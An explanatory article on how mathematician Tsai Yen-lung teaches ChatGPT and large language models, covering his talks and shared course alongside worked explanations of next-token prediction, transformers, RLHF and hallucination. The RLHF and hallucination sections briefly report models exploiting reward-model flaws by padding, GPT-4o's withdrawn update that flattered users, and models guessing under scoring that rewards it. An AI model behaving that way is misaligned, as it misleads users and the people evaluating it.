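# Tsai Yen-lung's public explanations of how ChatGPT and large language models work

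## Tsai Yen-lung's talks and courses on ChatGPT

Tsai Yen-lung (蔡炎龍) is a mathematician at National Chengchi University in Taipei who has explained ChatGPT and related systems to Taiwanese audiences since 2023. ChatGPT is a chat program that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. It writes its answers with a large language model, a program that works out which words are likely to come next in a text. ChatGPT is a type of generative AI, which also includes programs that make pictures. Tsai has given talks on generative AI to mathematicians and university teachers, and since spring 2025 has taught a course on it that students at many Taiwanese universities can take for credit.

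Tsai trained in mathematics, earning a bachelor's and a master's degree at National Chengchi University and a doctorate at the University of California. Tsai is now an associate professor in National Chengchi's Department of Mathematical Sciences. The university lists Tsai's fields as algebraic geometry and tropical geometry, followed by neural networks, deep learning and artificial intelligence.

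The profile also says that Tsai won the university's teaching excellence award five times between 2010 and 2020 and another teaching prize in 2024. Tsai ran the e-learning division of the university's teaching centre in 2011–12 and was dean of student affairs from August 2022 to July 2025. Tsai was therefore a senior administrator with a long record in online teaching at the time of the 2023 talks and the first run of the course, which helps to explain why staff from other universities were an audience from early on.

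### Talks to mathematicians and teachers

The earliest dated talk is "Generative AI: From Text to Images", which the Department of Applied Mathematics at National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University, in *Generative AI* (2023), announced for the afternoon of 14 March 2023. ChatGPT was then less than four months old. In the abstract, Tsai proposed to start with text, going from an older kind of network that reads in order to the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT. Pictures came second, with four more kinds of model:

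- Autoencoders squeeze an image into a short list of numbers and rebuild it.
- Variational autoencoders arrange those lists so that a new one, picked at random, also yields a plausible image.
- Generative adversarial networks (GANs) set one network to produce images and another to tell them from real ones.
- Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images, and then make new ones out of pure noise.

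The department gave Tsai one hour to cover six families of models, or about ten minutes for each, so the talk can only have been a survey, even for an audience of mathematicians. Tsai's abstract is consistent with this, as it lists the key ideas, strengths, weaknesses and uses of each model but no derivations.

Asia University, in Taichung, invited Tsai to give a more practical talk, held online, on the principles of ChatGPT and its applications in teaching. More than 200 staff and students listened, some of them together on campus, according to the university's notice, *亞大邀請政大學務長蔡炎龍,線上談「ChatGPT原理與教學上的應用」*. The notice also includes Tsai's advice that the most important thing in the age of AI is to ask good questions, which may be his only published remark from any of these talks.

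Asia University's notice of Tsai's talk is undated, but spring 2023 seems most likely. The talk must have come after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and a repository record of the notice dates from June 2024 at the latest. The university scheduled a day-long ChatGPT forum for 13 March 2023, chaired by the same president who invited Tsai (*2023 ChatGPT 在高等敎育和產業發展的應變及創新論壇*, 2023). The notice also says the university was the first in Taiwan to hold ChatGPT forums and lectures, a claim that would have seemed dated a year later. This evidence is circumstantial, and the talk may have taken place later in 2023.

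Tsai covered nearly the same material for colleagues at National Chengchi University in *生成式AI的原理和教學上的應用*, a video on the principles of generative AI and its uses in teaching. The video is on the website of the university's teaching centre, whose e-learning division Tsai once ran. The centre files it under digital teaching and gives no date.

### The shared course

The largest of these projects is a three-credit course, "Generative AI: Text and Image Synthesis Principles and Practice" (生成式AI:文字與圖像生成的原理與實務). It runs through the Taiwan AI College Alliance (TAICA), which Taiwan's Ministry of Education commissioned so that universities could pool their AI teaching. In its briefing for members, *聯盟學校暨課程說明會* (2025), TAICA counted 55 universities in the alliance and said it was intended for students who want to learn AI but whose own schools have limited resources for it.

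Tsai lectures live on Tuesdays from 4 to 7 p.m. Students elsewhere enrol at their own university, where a local teacher recruits the assistants and marks all the work. TAICA calls this a satellite course. The local teacher does not have to attend the live sessions, but the home university must credit that teacher with at least half of the normal teaching load.

National Chengchi University's *生成式 AI* set the class size at about 2,000 for the course's first run in spring 2025, with 500 places for the university's own students. The autumn outline, National Chengchi University's *生成式AI* (2025), raised the class size to 2,500, again kept 500 places for the university, and let partner schools set their own limits. At the autumn ratio of one teaching assistant to every 30 students, 2,000 students at partner universities would need about 67 assistants.

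These are planned sizes, and total enrollment is unclear. National Central University's *生成式AI* reports that 37 students took the course in spring 2025, and Tunghai University's *生成式AI*, an undated course listing, shows 50. Thirty-seven students at each of 55 universities would come to about 2,000, so the plan was plausible. But there is no evidence that every member offered the course, and two schools are a small sample.

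Tsai streams the lectures through a Facebook group that the mathematics department runs, and keeps recordings on a YouTube channel named Iveai ("I've AI"). By July 2025 the channel held the whole spring course, and Tsai had also put a complete set of slides online. For the spring course, Tsai preferred local teachers who knew the basics of deep learning and had taught something similar, but did not require this. For the autumn, Tsai told the local teachers that they did not need to know much about generative AI or Python, the programming language of the exercises, because they could use the videos and slides.

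Students need little preparation for Tsai's course. They must be able to use Google Colab, a service that runs Python in a web browser, and Tsai suggests spending five US dollars on access to OpenAI's models. *臺灣大專校院人工智慧學程聯盟115-1學期主導課程*, National University of Tainan's list of the alliance's courses for autumn 2026, gives programming, calculus, probability and linear algebra as the background for National Taiwan University's machine learning course, but lists no mathematics for Tsai's. Tsai reviews basic matrix operations in the week on the mathematics of transformers.

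The audience for this kind of teaching extends well beyond computer science. National Chengchi University (2025) found that the college of commerce sent the most students to the alliance's courses over three semesters, followed by social sciences, informatics and science. Those figures cover all the alliance courses the university handled, so they are only a guide to who attends Tsai's classes. National Chengchi and Tunghai both open his course only to students in their third year or above.

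Tsai reworked the programme between the spring and autumn semesters of 2025. Both versions have sixteen weekly sessions and the same description, which puts hands-on work first and uses theory to support it. Only three sessions deal mainly with how text generation works, one on neural networks in general and two on language models. In others, students build a chatbot, connect a model to a collection of documents, and design agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in several steps. Tsai cut the final sessions on image generation from five to three, which made room for a week on popular tools and one on recent trends.

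The session titles also became more approachable. In spring, Tsai called the first session on text generation "Text-generating AI and large language models". By autumn, its title was 「大型語言模型原來這麼簡單」, roughly "So large language models are this simple", though the listed contents had not changed.

In the 2023 talk, Tsai presented GANs as one of the working methods for making realistic images. The 2025 outlines describe them as the former hope of generative AI and include an explanation of why they have dropped out of the mainstream "for now". In the session on trends, Tsai planned to discuss how and why models that predict text and models that make images by diffusion are taking on each other's tasks. Developers had by then begun to build image generators that predict pieces of a picture one after another, as a language model does with words, and text generators that start from noise.

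The course is running again in autumn 2026. Students are due to present their final projects on 22 December in Gather.town, an online space where visitors move between displays as at a conference. National University of Tainan does not give a total class size for this run.

### A book in preparation, and the limits of the record

Tsai has also worked on a book, and set up the GitHub repository *Generative-AI-Book* as a workspace for its sample programs. The repository gives the book's provisional title as 《生成式 AI:魔導師的養成書》, roughly "Generative AI: A Book for Training Mages". It is unclear whether the book has been published, under that title or another. The repository has no releases, but GitHub releases are software packages, so this doesn't show whether a printed book came out.

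Nearly all the written material about Tsai's explanations consists of plans and announcements. The 2023 abstract and the two 2025 outlines were written before the events, and Asia University's notice preserves only a remark or two from a whole lecture. Readers can learn from an outline that Tsai scheduled the mathematics of transformers for 30 September 2025, but not which examples and comparisons Tsai used that afternoon, or which qualifications Tsai added aloud to a title like "So large language models are this simple". Those details are in the recordings and slides. The written record alone is therefore enough to judge Tsai's selection and order of topics, but only rarely Tsai's wording.

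### Five basic terms

A few terms with standard meanings recur throughout Tsai's subject. Some good examples come from another Taiwanese lecturer, Hung-yi Lee of National Taiwan University.

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text. Lee's *一堂課搞懂生成式人工智慧的原理* starts with the characters 人工, "artificial". The model in its example gives a probability of 0.5 to 智, which begins the word for intelligence, and 0.2 to 呼, which begins the word for breathing (as in artificial respiration). The English word "how" gets a probability near zero. The program then picks one candidate at random according to these probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers.

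The pieces are **tokens**, the units of text that a model reads and writes. A token can be a word, part of a word or a character. In Lee's example, each token is one Chinese character. In English, a short common word is often a single token, and a long rare one may split into several. Every model has a fixed list of tokens, its vocabulary, which must cover whatever the model may need to write, in any language.

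To compute the probabilities, a modern language model uses a **neural network**, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers that training on examples has set. Its basic unit multiplies each input by a number, adds up the results with one more number, and passes the sum through a simple function f:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

If the inputs are 2 and 1, the multipliers w are 0.5 and −0.3, and b is 0.1, then the sum is 1.0 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.8. A common choice of f leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the output here is 0.8. A network consists of layers of these units, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. Training repeatedly compares the network's final output with the correct answer and adjusts all the multipliers slightly to reduce the error.

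Each adjustable number, every w and every b, is a **parameter**. Tsai's students encounter them in the second week, when they build a network that recognises handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard collection of small images. Each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. As an illustration, a network with one middle layer of 100 units and ten outputs, one per digit, would have (784 × 100 + 100) + (100 × 10 + 10) = 79,510 parameters, though Tsai's exercise may use a different layer size. Large language models have billions. A model stores everything it learns in training in its parameters, and developers can start from them to train it further. In National Taiwan University's *大型語言模型的學習歷程*, Lee describes how each stage of training begins with the parameters that the previous stage produced.

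The last term, **prompt**, is the text that a user gives the model to continue or answer. "Which is the highest mountain in Taiwan?" is a prompt, and so is a ten-page contract followed by a request for a summary. A prompt changes the text that the model has to continue, and therefore the probabilities of what could come next, without changing the model's parameters.

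## Next-token prediction, from recurrent networks to transformers

Tsai's session 「大型語言模型原來這麼簡單」 (large language models turn out to be this simple) covers recurrent networks and transformers. In National Chengchi University's outline, Tsai describes both as neural networks with "memory" (「記憶」). Recurrent networks come first, as in Tsai's plan for the 2023 talk at National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University. This order is sensible because the transformer is easiest to understand as a fix for the recurrent network's weaknesses.

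### One token at a time

The simple part is the procedure for producing text. Next-token prediction means estimating which token comes next, adding one to the text, and repeating. At each step the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a formula named softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total:

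pᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ))

Tsai was teaching this formula two years before ChatGPT came out. *深度學習入門* (2020), a set of introductory slides on deep learning, applies it to a network that sorts photographs into Formosan black bears, pigs and pythons. Scores of 1.9, 1.1 and 0.2 become probabilities of 61%, 28% and 11%. A language model does the same with tokens in place of animals. Lee's *大型語言模型的學習歷程* explains that choosing the next token is a classification problem, with one class for every token in the vocabulary.

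In an invented example, a model has to continue "She poured the tea into the", and the only candidates are "cup" with a score of 3, "pot" with 1 and "sink" with 0. Raising e to each score gives about 20.09, 2.72 and 1, and dividing these by their sum, 23.80, gives probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The program then draws a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.84 selects "cup", the next 0.11 of the range selects "pot", and the rest selects "sink". If the draw selects "cup", the program appends it, and the network scores the whole vocabulary again for the text "She poured the tea into the cup". This repeats until the program draws a special token that marks the end of the answer.

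Because the word is drawn at random, the chance that ten runs of this example all produce "cup" is only about 18%. An early difference also affects everything after it, since the likely continuations of a text containing "sink" differ from those of one containing "cup". Developers can control how much the answers vary by dividing the scores by a number, called the temperature, before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "cup" rises to 0.98, and at 2 it falls to 0.63.

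But replies that are worded differently can still give the same answer. In his 2025 introductory lecture, Lee uses the example of a question about Taiwan's highest mountain. The reply can begin with the character for "jade", "is" or "answer", and all three lead to Yushan, or Jade Mountain. Lee says the model is very unlikely to reply "sandwich" (三明治), because its first character has a very low probability after such a question.

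### Recurrent networks and why distant words fade

Tsai's 2020 slides show why the simplest way to compute these scores, looking only at the latest character, fails. Tsai takes the sentence 今天天氣很好 ("the weather is very good today") and tries to write a function that turns each character into the next one. It should turn 今 into 天, the first 天 into another 天, and the second 天 into 氣. A function cannot give two different results for the same input, and Tsai comments on the slide that this is not a function at all.

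A recurrent neural network (RNN) gets around the problem by adding a second input, a running summary of the text so far. Both inputs have to be numbers. The simplest way to turn a word into numbers is a long list with a 1 in that word's position and 0 everywhere else, but this makes every word equally different from every other. Word embeddings, which Tsai's outline puts in the same session, are shorter lists that the network learns in training. Words with similar meanings have similar lists, as Ho explains in *Transformer and Attention*.

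A toy version with two numbers per word might have "cat" at (0.9, 0.1), "dog" at (0.8, 0.2) and "Tuesday" at (−0.3, 0.9). The dot product measures how well two lists match by multiplying them position by position and adding the results. It is 0.74 for "cat" and "dog" and −0.18 for "cat" and "Tuesday".

At step t, the network combines the embedding of the current token, xₜ, with the summary from the previous step, hₜ₋₁:

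hₜ = tanh(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + b)

W and U are tables of parameters, b is a list of parameters, and tanh is a function that maps any number to one between −1 and 1. The network uses the same W, U and b at every step. It computes the scores for the next token from hₜ, which researchers call the hidden state. In Tsai's sentence, the summary holds 今 when the first 天 arrives and 今天 when the second one does. The inputs now differ, so the outputs can too. Tsai writes out a small case with two inputs and two recurrent units, and points out that each unit is an ordinary unit with four inputs.

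The weakness of this design shows up even when the summary is a single number. If W is 1, U is 0.5, b is 0 and the input is a 1 followed by zeros, the summary is 0.76 after the first token, 0.36 after the second, 0.18 after the third and 0.09 after the fourth. By the tenth it is about 0.001, so almost nothing of the first token remains. Real networks have hundreds of numbers in the summary and can in principle learn values that preserve some of them for longer.

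Training makes this hard to learn, though. To adjust the parameters, the training program traces an error at the end of the text back towards the beginning, multiplying by another factor at each step. Tsai's slides show this chain of multiplications, with a warning that the product often reaches zero before it gets to the front. This is the vanishing gradient problem. With a factor of 0.5 per step, about a millionth of the signal is left after twenty steps. So if a network gets a verb wrong because its subject came twenty words earlier, it receives almost no correction for how it handled the subject.

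Tsai calls the LSTM and the GRU the recurrent network's 「兩大救星」 (two great saviours) and adds that people who say "RNN" usually mean one of them. Both use gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old content to keep. If an LSTM gate stays at 0.99, about 82% of a stored value remains after twenty steps.

These networks were useful for more than text. In the same slides, Tsai uses an LSTM, trained on ten years of data at a time, to predict how many home runs baseball players will hit. It predicted the right range for five of the six players whose 2017 results Tsai shows. Tsai also includes a machine-generated imitation of Shakespeare, translated into Chinese, which has named speakers and solemn talk of death and suffering but no discernible meaning.

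Even with gates, a recurrent chatbot had a bottleneck. In the sequence-to-sequence design, an encoder network reads the question and a decoder network writes the reply. In the basic version, the decoder receives only the encoder's final summary, which is the same length whether the question has ten words or a thousand.

### Attention and the transformer

Attention removes the bottleneck by letting the decoder use the encoder's state at every position. Tsai explains this in *數學軟體應用*, slides for a course on applications of mathematical software. The decoder's current state is the query, and each encoder state is a key. The network computes how strongly the query relates to each key, and Tsai notes that a single artificial neuron or even a dot product is enough for this. Softmax, which Tsai calls "our old friend", then turns the results into weights that add up to 1.

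On his next slide, Tsai asks whether attention can work without a recurrent network. Vaswani and colleagues, then mostly at Google, showed that it can when they introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). The transformer uses self-attention, in which each token draws information directly from other tokens in the same text rather than from a running summary.

For every token, the network multiplies the embedding by three tables of parameters to get three new lists of numbers. The query represents what the token is looking for, the key is what other tokens' queries match against, and the value is the information to pass on. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into tables Q, K and V, the whole operation is

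Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where QKᵀ holds the dot product of every query with every key, and d is the number of entries in each key. Softmax works along each row, so each token gets its own set of weights.

In a simple example with two tokens, the current token's query is (1, 0), its own key is (1, 0), and the earlier token's key is (0, 1). The dot products are 1 and 0. Since d is 2, dividing by √2 gives 0.71 and 0, and softmax turns these into weights of about 0.67 and 0.33. If the two values are (10, 0) and (0, 10), the output is 0.67 × (10, 0) + 0.33 × (0, 10) = (6.7, 3.3). About two thirds of the current token's new representation therefore comes from its own value, and the rest from the earlier token's.

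Dividing by √d helps with training. Dot products of long lists tend to be large, and large scores make softmax give nearly all the weight to one token. Small changes in the parameters then hardly alter the weights, which makes the parameters hard to train. In the example, changing the query from (1, 0) to (4, 0) would make the weights 0.94 and 0.06.

A transformer multiplies the thousandth token's query directly by the first token's key, so the connection between them does not weaken over 999 steps as it would in a recurrent network. The formula ignores word order, so a transformer needs separate information about each token's position. In models like GPT, each token can use only itself and earlier tokens, because later tokens do not exist yet when the model is generating text.

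A full transformer has many layers, each with several attention operations side by side. Lee's *今日的語言模型是如何做文字接龍的*, a lecture on how today's language models work, divides the process into five steps. The program splits the text into tokens, then turns them into embeddings. Attention brings in context, and a feed-forward network, made of ordinary units like those in Tsai's second week, processes each token further. The model repeats the attention and feed-forward steps many times before an output layer produces the scores.

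A transformer compares each token with itself and every earlier token, so a text of 1,000 tokens requires about half a million comparisons, and doubling the length roughly quadruples that number. But in training, a transformer can process all the positions at once, whereas a recurrent network has to finish one token before it starts the next. That made much larger models practical. According to Lee's *Chat-GPT 背後的關鍵技術*, the first GPT had 117 million parameters in 2018, GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion in 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. The training text grew over the same period from 1 gigabyte to 570.

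### What "memory" means here

Tsai puts the word "memory" in quotation marks in the outline, appropriately, because it covers two quite different mechanisms. A recurrent network carries a summary forward and never goes back to the original words, so anything the summary loses is gone. A transformer keeps a representation of every earlier token in its context, the stretch of text it can work with at one time, and uses these representations again for each new token. This is closer to having the page open than to remembering it. Once a conversation outgrows the context, the earliest parts must be dropped or replaced with a shorter summary.

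Neither mechanism lets a model remember earlier conversations. Even within a conversation, when a user asks a follow-up such as "And the second highest?", the chat program sends the model the first question and its answer again along with the new question, as Lee's 2025 lecture shows. Without them, the model could not infer that the user meant mountains. Lee compares the model to someone in a small room without daylight, who knows only what comes in through the prompt. Developers even have to supply today's date, which they put in a standing instruction at the start of each conversation. Chat products that seem to remember a user from last week generally do so by saving notes or old chats and adding them to the new prompt.

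Readers who take "memory" in its everyday sense could easily expect too much. The word fits recurrent networks best, and "access to the earlier text" would be more accurate for transformers.

### The word chain, and whether models look ahead

In *Chat-GPT 背後的關鍵技術*, Lee uses a different image for ChatGPT's whole process, 文字接龍 (a word chain). The name comes from a party game in which each player must start from the last character of the previous player's phrase. Tsai's slides describe the process more plainly as using one character or word to predict the next.

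The word chain analogy shows that the model adds to a text piece by piece. It could also mislead anyone who takes the game's rules literally, because only the last character counts in the game, while a language model uses everything in its context. A function that takes only the last character as input is the one that failed on Tsai's example, 今天天氣很好.

Lee adds that playing the chain well is hard. After "water boils at", the most likely number in degrees Celsius is 100, but that should change if the sentence began with "at half an atmosphere of pressure". To predict the right number, the model must have learned some physics from its training text. Whole tasks can also be framed as continuations. *Chat-GPT 背後的關鍵技術* shows GPT-2 producing a summary when a long article ends with "TL;DR", internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read", because a summary usually follows it.

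So "it only predicts the next word" fairly describes a model's output but is a poor guide to what happens inside it. The best-known evidence comes from a poetry experiment in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025). Researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it, and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The researchers wanted to know whether the model had chosen the rhyme before starting the line or only when it reached the end.

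They used a simplified stand-in for the network to separate its internal activity into features, patterns that often correspond to a recognisable word or idea. At the line break, before the model had begun writing the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green" instead, the line ended in "green", which does not rhyme. The words before the ending also changed so that the new line made sense.

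The interventions are the strong part of this study because they showed that changing the feature changed the line, whereas a feature that is merely active might be a by-product. This refutes the idea that the model picks each word with no regard for where the sentence is going. The model was still predicting the next token, since it computed probabilities for every earlier word before producing "rabbit" last. Planning can help with this, because a model that has settled on an ending can better predict the words that lead there. It is less certain how common such planning is. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

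Yoshida's *生成AIの仕組み* (2026), teaching material from the University of Tokyo, describes text generation as predicting the next character or word, but adds in a footnote that reasoning models are different. These newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer. They still generally produce those steps one token at a time, so they differ in their training and in how much they write before the user sees an answer.

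### Token prediction and diffusion

In the outline's session on trends, Tsai describes the growing overlap between token prediction and diffusion as 「互相攻佔」 (invading each other's territory). A token predictor generates one piece at a time and normally cannot change it afterwards, while a diffusion model revises the whole picture in every round, often for dozens of rounds.

Predicting an image pixel by pixel was long unattractive because it takes so many steps. Lee calculated in a 2025 lecture that a picture of 1024 × 1024 pixels would take about a million, as many as writing the whole novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*. The solution is to train an encoder that turns patches of the image into tokens and a decoder that turns tokens back into an image. If each token stands for a patch of 16 × 16 pixels, the same picture needs only 4,096 tokens. A single model can then take in and produce both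 words and pictures, which is a large part of the method's appeal.

Diffusion models, in turn, have been adapted to generate text. One common version starts with a row of blanks and fills in several in each round, using the words on both sides. This still fits the definition of a language model in Google's machine learning course, which covers estimating the probability of a token anywhere within a longer sequence.

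The appeal of diffusion models is their speed. A token predictor needs 500 rounds to write 500 tokens, while a diffusion model that fills 25 blanks at a time needs 20. But the diffusion model chooses the words in each round independently of each other. If a sentence could name either New York or Los Angeles, a model that fills both blanks at once may write "New Angeles".

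## Training with human feedback, and why Tsai stresses good questions

A network that has learned only to predict text is a poor assistant. Lee demonstrates this in National Taiwan University's *「預訓練–對齊」(Pretrain-Alignment)範式的強大與極限*, a lecture on the power and limits of the usual training method. Asked "What is Machine Learning?", a version of Meta's Llama 2 at this stage writes a reasonable two-sentence definition, then repeats it. Further training changes its behaviour greatly, although it still works by predicting tokens.

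Tsai's 2025 outlines do not list the stages of this training. The sixth session covers well-known language models and their uses. LoRA, a fine-tuning method, appears only in the sessions on images. Lee's lectures go through the stages, comparing them to a child's early years at home, school, and going out into the world.

### From text predictor to assistant

Pretraining needs no labels, because the correct next token is whatever the writer put there. In Lee's *大型語言模型的學習歷程*, a model continuing "Taiwan's highest mountain is" gives a probability of 0.73 to the right character, 玉 ("jade"), and splits the rest between two wrong ones. The training program measures the error as minus the natural logarithm of the right token's probability, which is 0.31 here. At a probability of 0.9, it would be 0.11. The goal of training is to reduce this error over trillions of tokens.

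The second stage, supervised fine-tuning, uses the same calculation on different text. People write example answers to questions, and the developers mark which part belongs to the user and which to the AI. The model learns to follow a question with an answer. After pretraining alone, it might well respond with another question, since people on web forums often do.

Writing good answers is slow. In National Taiwan University's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, Lee points out that people have an easier job in the third stage, where they only compare answers. Someone who would struggle to write a good poem can often still say which of two is better. Lee gives the example of a question about the highest mountain with two replies, "Does anyone know?" and "Yushan", where the person marks the second as better.

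A reward model turns these comparisons into scores. It is a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and produces one number, the reward. If answers A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, the estimated probability that a person will prefer A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

With rewards of 2 and 1, the difference is 1 and the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Rewards of 12 and 11 would also give 0.73, because the probability depends only on the difference. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

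The language model then writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In an example from University of Waterloo teaching slides, a user who likes Nirvana and Pearl Jam and knows all their songs asks for other rock from the 1990s. The reply begins with a song by each band. The reward model gives it −0.4, and training makes such replies less likely.

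No person has to read the answers at this point, so developers can run the process on a large scale. The drawback is that the language model also learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. If the reward model slightly favours long answers, the language model will learn to pad. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty when the model drifts from its fine-tuned version:

adjusted reward = r − β × ln(p_new / p_old)

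Here p_old and p_new are the probabilities of the answer under the old and new versions, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.02, the penalty for an answer that has become 1,000 times as likely is about 0.14.

This penalty cannot help if people's preferences are a bad guide. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company partly blamed a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

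### InstructGPT

OpenAI described the three-stage method in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT. Po (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback (RLHF)* that earlier text predictors needed heavy fine-tuning for each task before they could serve a user's goals.

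Ouyang and colleagues used three datasets, all tiny compared with pretraining data. The first had about 13,000 prompts with answers written by people, for fine-tuning. The second had about 33,000 prompts with several answers each, which people ranked from best to worst to train the reward model. Ranking four answers yields six pairs to learn from, and ranking nine yields 36. The third had about 31,000 prompts without human answers, for reinforcement learning.

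The best-known result is that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The raters were judging replies to requests that came mostly from OpenAI's customers, and GPT-3 often failed to do what the customer asked. Human feedback had trained the smaller model to make much better use of its knowledge, but the result does not mean that it had more knowledge than GPT-3.

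Prompting could close some of the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT. Raters preferred InstructGPT to a GPT-3 model of the same size about 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. The raters agreed with one another in only about 73% of comparisons, so the reward model was trained on fairly noisy data.

### Rewards from checkable answers

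The biggest addition since then is reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result. Maths problems with known answers and code that has to pass tests don't need a reward model. The Chinese company DeepSeek demonstrated this in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The company started with a pretrained model, skipped fine-tuning on human answers, and gave equal weight to rewards for correct final answers and for using the right format. The model's average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

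DeepSeek had the model try each problem several times and compared each attempt with the group. Suppose all four attempts at a problem use the right format but only one is correct, so the rewards for correctness are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the correct attempt 1.73 and each of the others −0.58, so the program makes the correct attempt more likely and the others less likely. If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, the model learns nothing from the problem, so the problems need to be about the right difficulty for the model.

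During this training, the model began to write much longer reasoning before its answers and to recheck its steps, without human examples to learn from. Its reasoning was also hard to read and mixed languages. For the finished product, DeepSeek-R1, the company brought back fine-tuning on selected examples and a reward model for helpfulness. An account of ChatGPT's training that ends with human feedback was fair in spring 2023, but it now leaves out the stage behind much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming.

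### Why the question matters

Tsai told the Asia University audience that giving the right instructions is the key to using ChatGPT, and that the most important thing in the age of AI is 「問好問題」 (asking good questions). According to the university's notice, Tsai added that ChatGPT can have a positive effect only if people ask it the right questions.

The advice follows from how the program works, since changing the prompt changes which answers are likely. In a 2024 lecture, Lee contrasts ChatGPT with a translation program. Given a Chinese sentence about the course, the translation program can only translate it, but ChatGPT could also summarise it or reply to it, so the user has to say which they want.

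Chien Lee-feng, formerly the head of Google Taiwan, gave advice similar to Tsai's in a radio interview that the Taiwan FactCheck Center published as *AI迎來真正「電腦」時代!未來80分才及格,教育要小心「大腦外包」* (2023). Chien argued that children should understand that asking questions matters far more than solving them, and that they need not learn a subject in depth, only well enough to ask ChatGPT about it. The second claim is doubtful, because judging whether an answer is right often takes more knowledge than asking for it.

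When Tsai gave this advice, special phrases could make a large difference, but they seem to help newer models less. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic problems, and one OpenAI model's accuracy rose from 18% to 79%. Newer models do this kind of reasoning unprompted. Meincke and colleagues at the Wharton School tested a similar instruction in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025). Two of OpenAI's reasoning models improved by only about 3% on hard science questions, and a Google model got slightly worse. The reasoning models also took 20 to 80% longer to answer.

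But a prompt's content still matters a great deal. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban and colleagues split complete instructions for tasks such as programming and arithmetic into pieces and revealed one piece per message. Performance fell by 39% on average across 15 models, including some of the strongest then available. The models tended to make early guesses about what was missing and then stick to them. When the researchers listed the same pieces in a single message, the models kept about 95% of their original performance, so the missing information did much more harm than the rewording.

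These results are from 2025, and current models may be better at handling instructions that arrive in pieces. They can also ask the user for missing details or search for them. But a manager still has to tell the model which of two suppliers is already ruled out. Tsai's advice to ask good questions holds up well if it means stating the goal, the relevant facts and the limits, though advice to learn clever phrasing is mostly out of date.

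### Fluent answers that are false

Even a good question can get a false answer, because pretraining rewards likely text and a false sentence can be as fluent as a true one. Adam Kalai and colleagues examined this problem in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), where "hallucinate" means to produce plausible falsehoods. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

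Their explanation has two parts, and the first concerns pretraining. A network can learn spelling from many examples because it follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, so a model that has seen a person's birthday once, or never, has little to go on. Kalai and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that the error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

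The second part explains why later training does not remove the problem. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only help, as in a multiple-choice exam with no penalty for mistakes. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. A model that is 60% sure would then score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average by guessing, which is worse than the 0 points it would get for "I don't know".

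When OpenAI published the paper, it compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and almost never declined to answer. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined the rest. Ranking by correct answers alone puts the older model first, even though it made nearly three times as many errors. If each wrong answer lost a point, the older model would score −51 per 100 questions and the newer one −4.

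This is good evidence that common scoring methods hide the difference, but weaker evidence that they cause the errors, because Kalai and colleagues did not train models under both kinds of scoring and compare them. The theory also does not imply that false answers are inevitable. A program that always replied "I don't know" would never give one, but it would be useless.

### Retrieval-augmented generation

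Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives the model a better source to rely on than its parameters. Tsai devotes a full session to it, in which students build their own system with LangChain, a set of programming tools. In spring 2025, Tsai also invited an industry speaker to discuss the uses and difficulties of RAG in finance.

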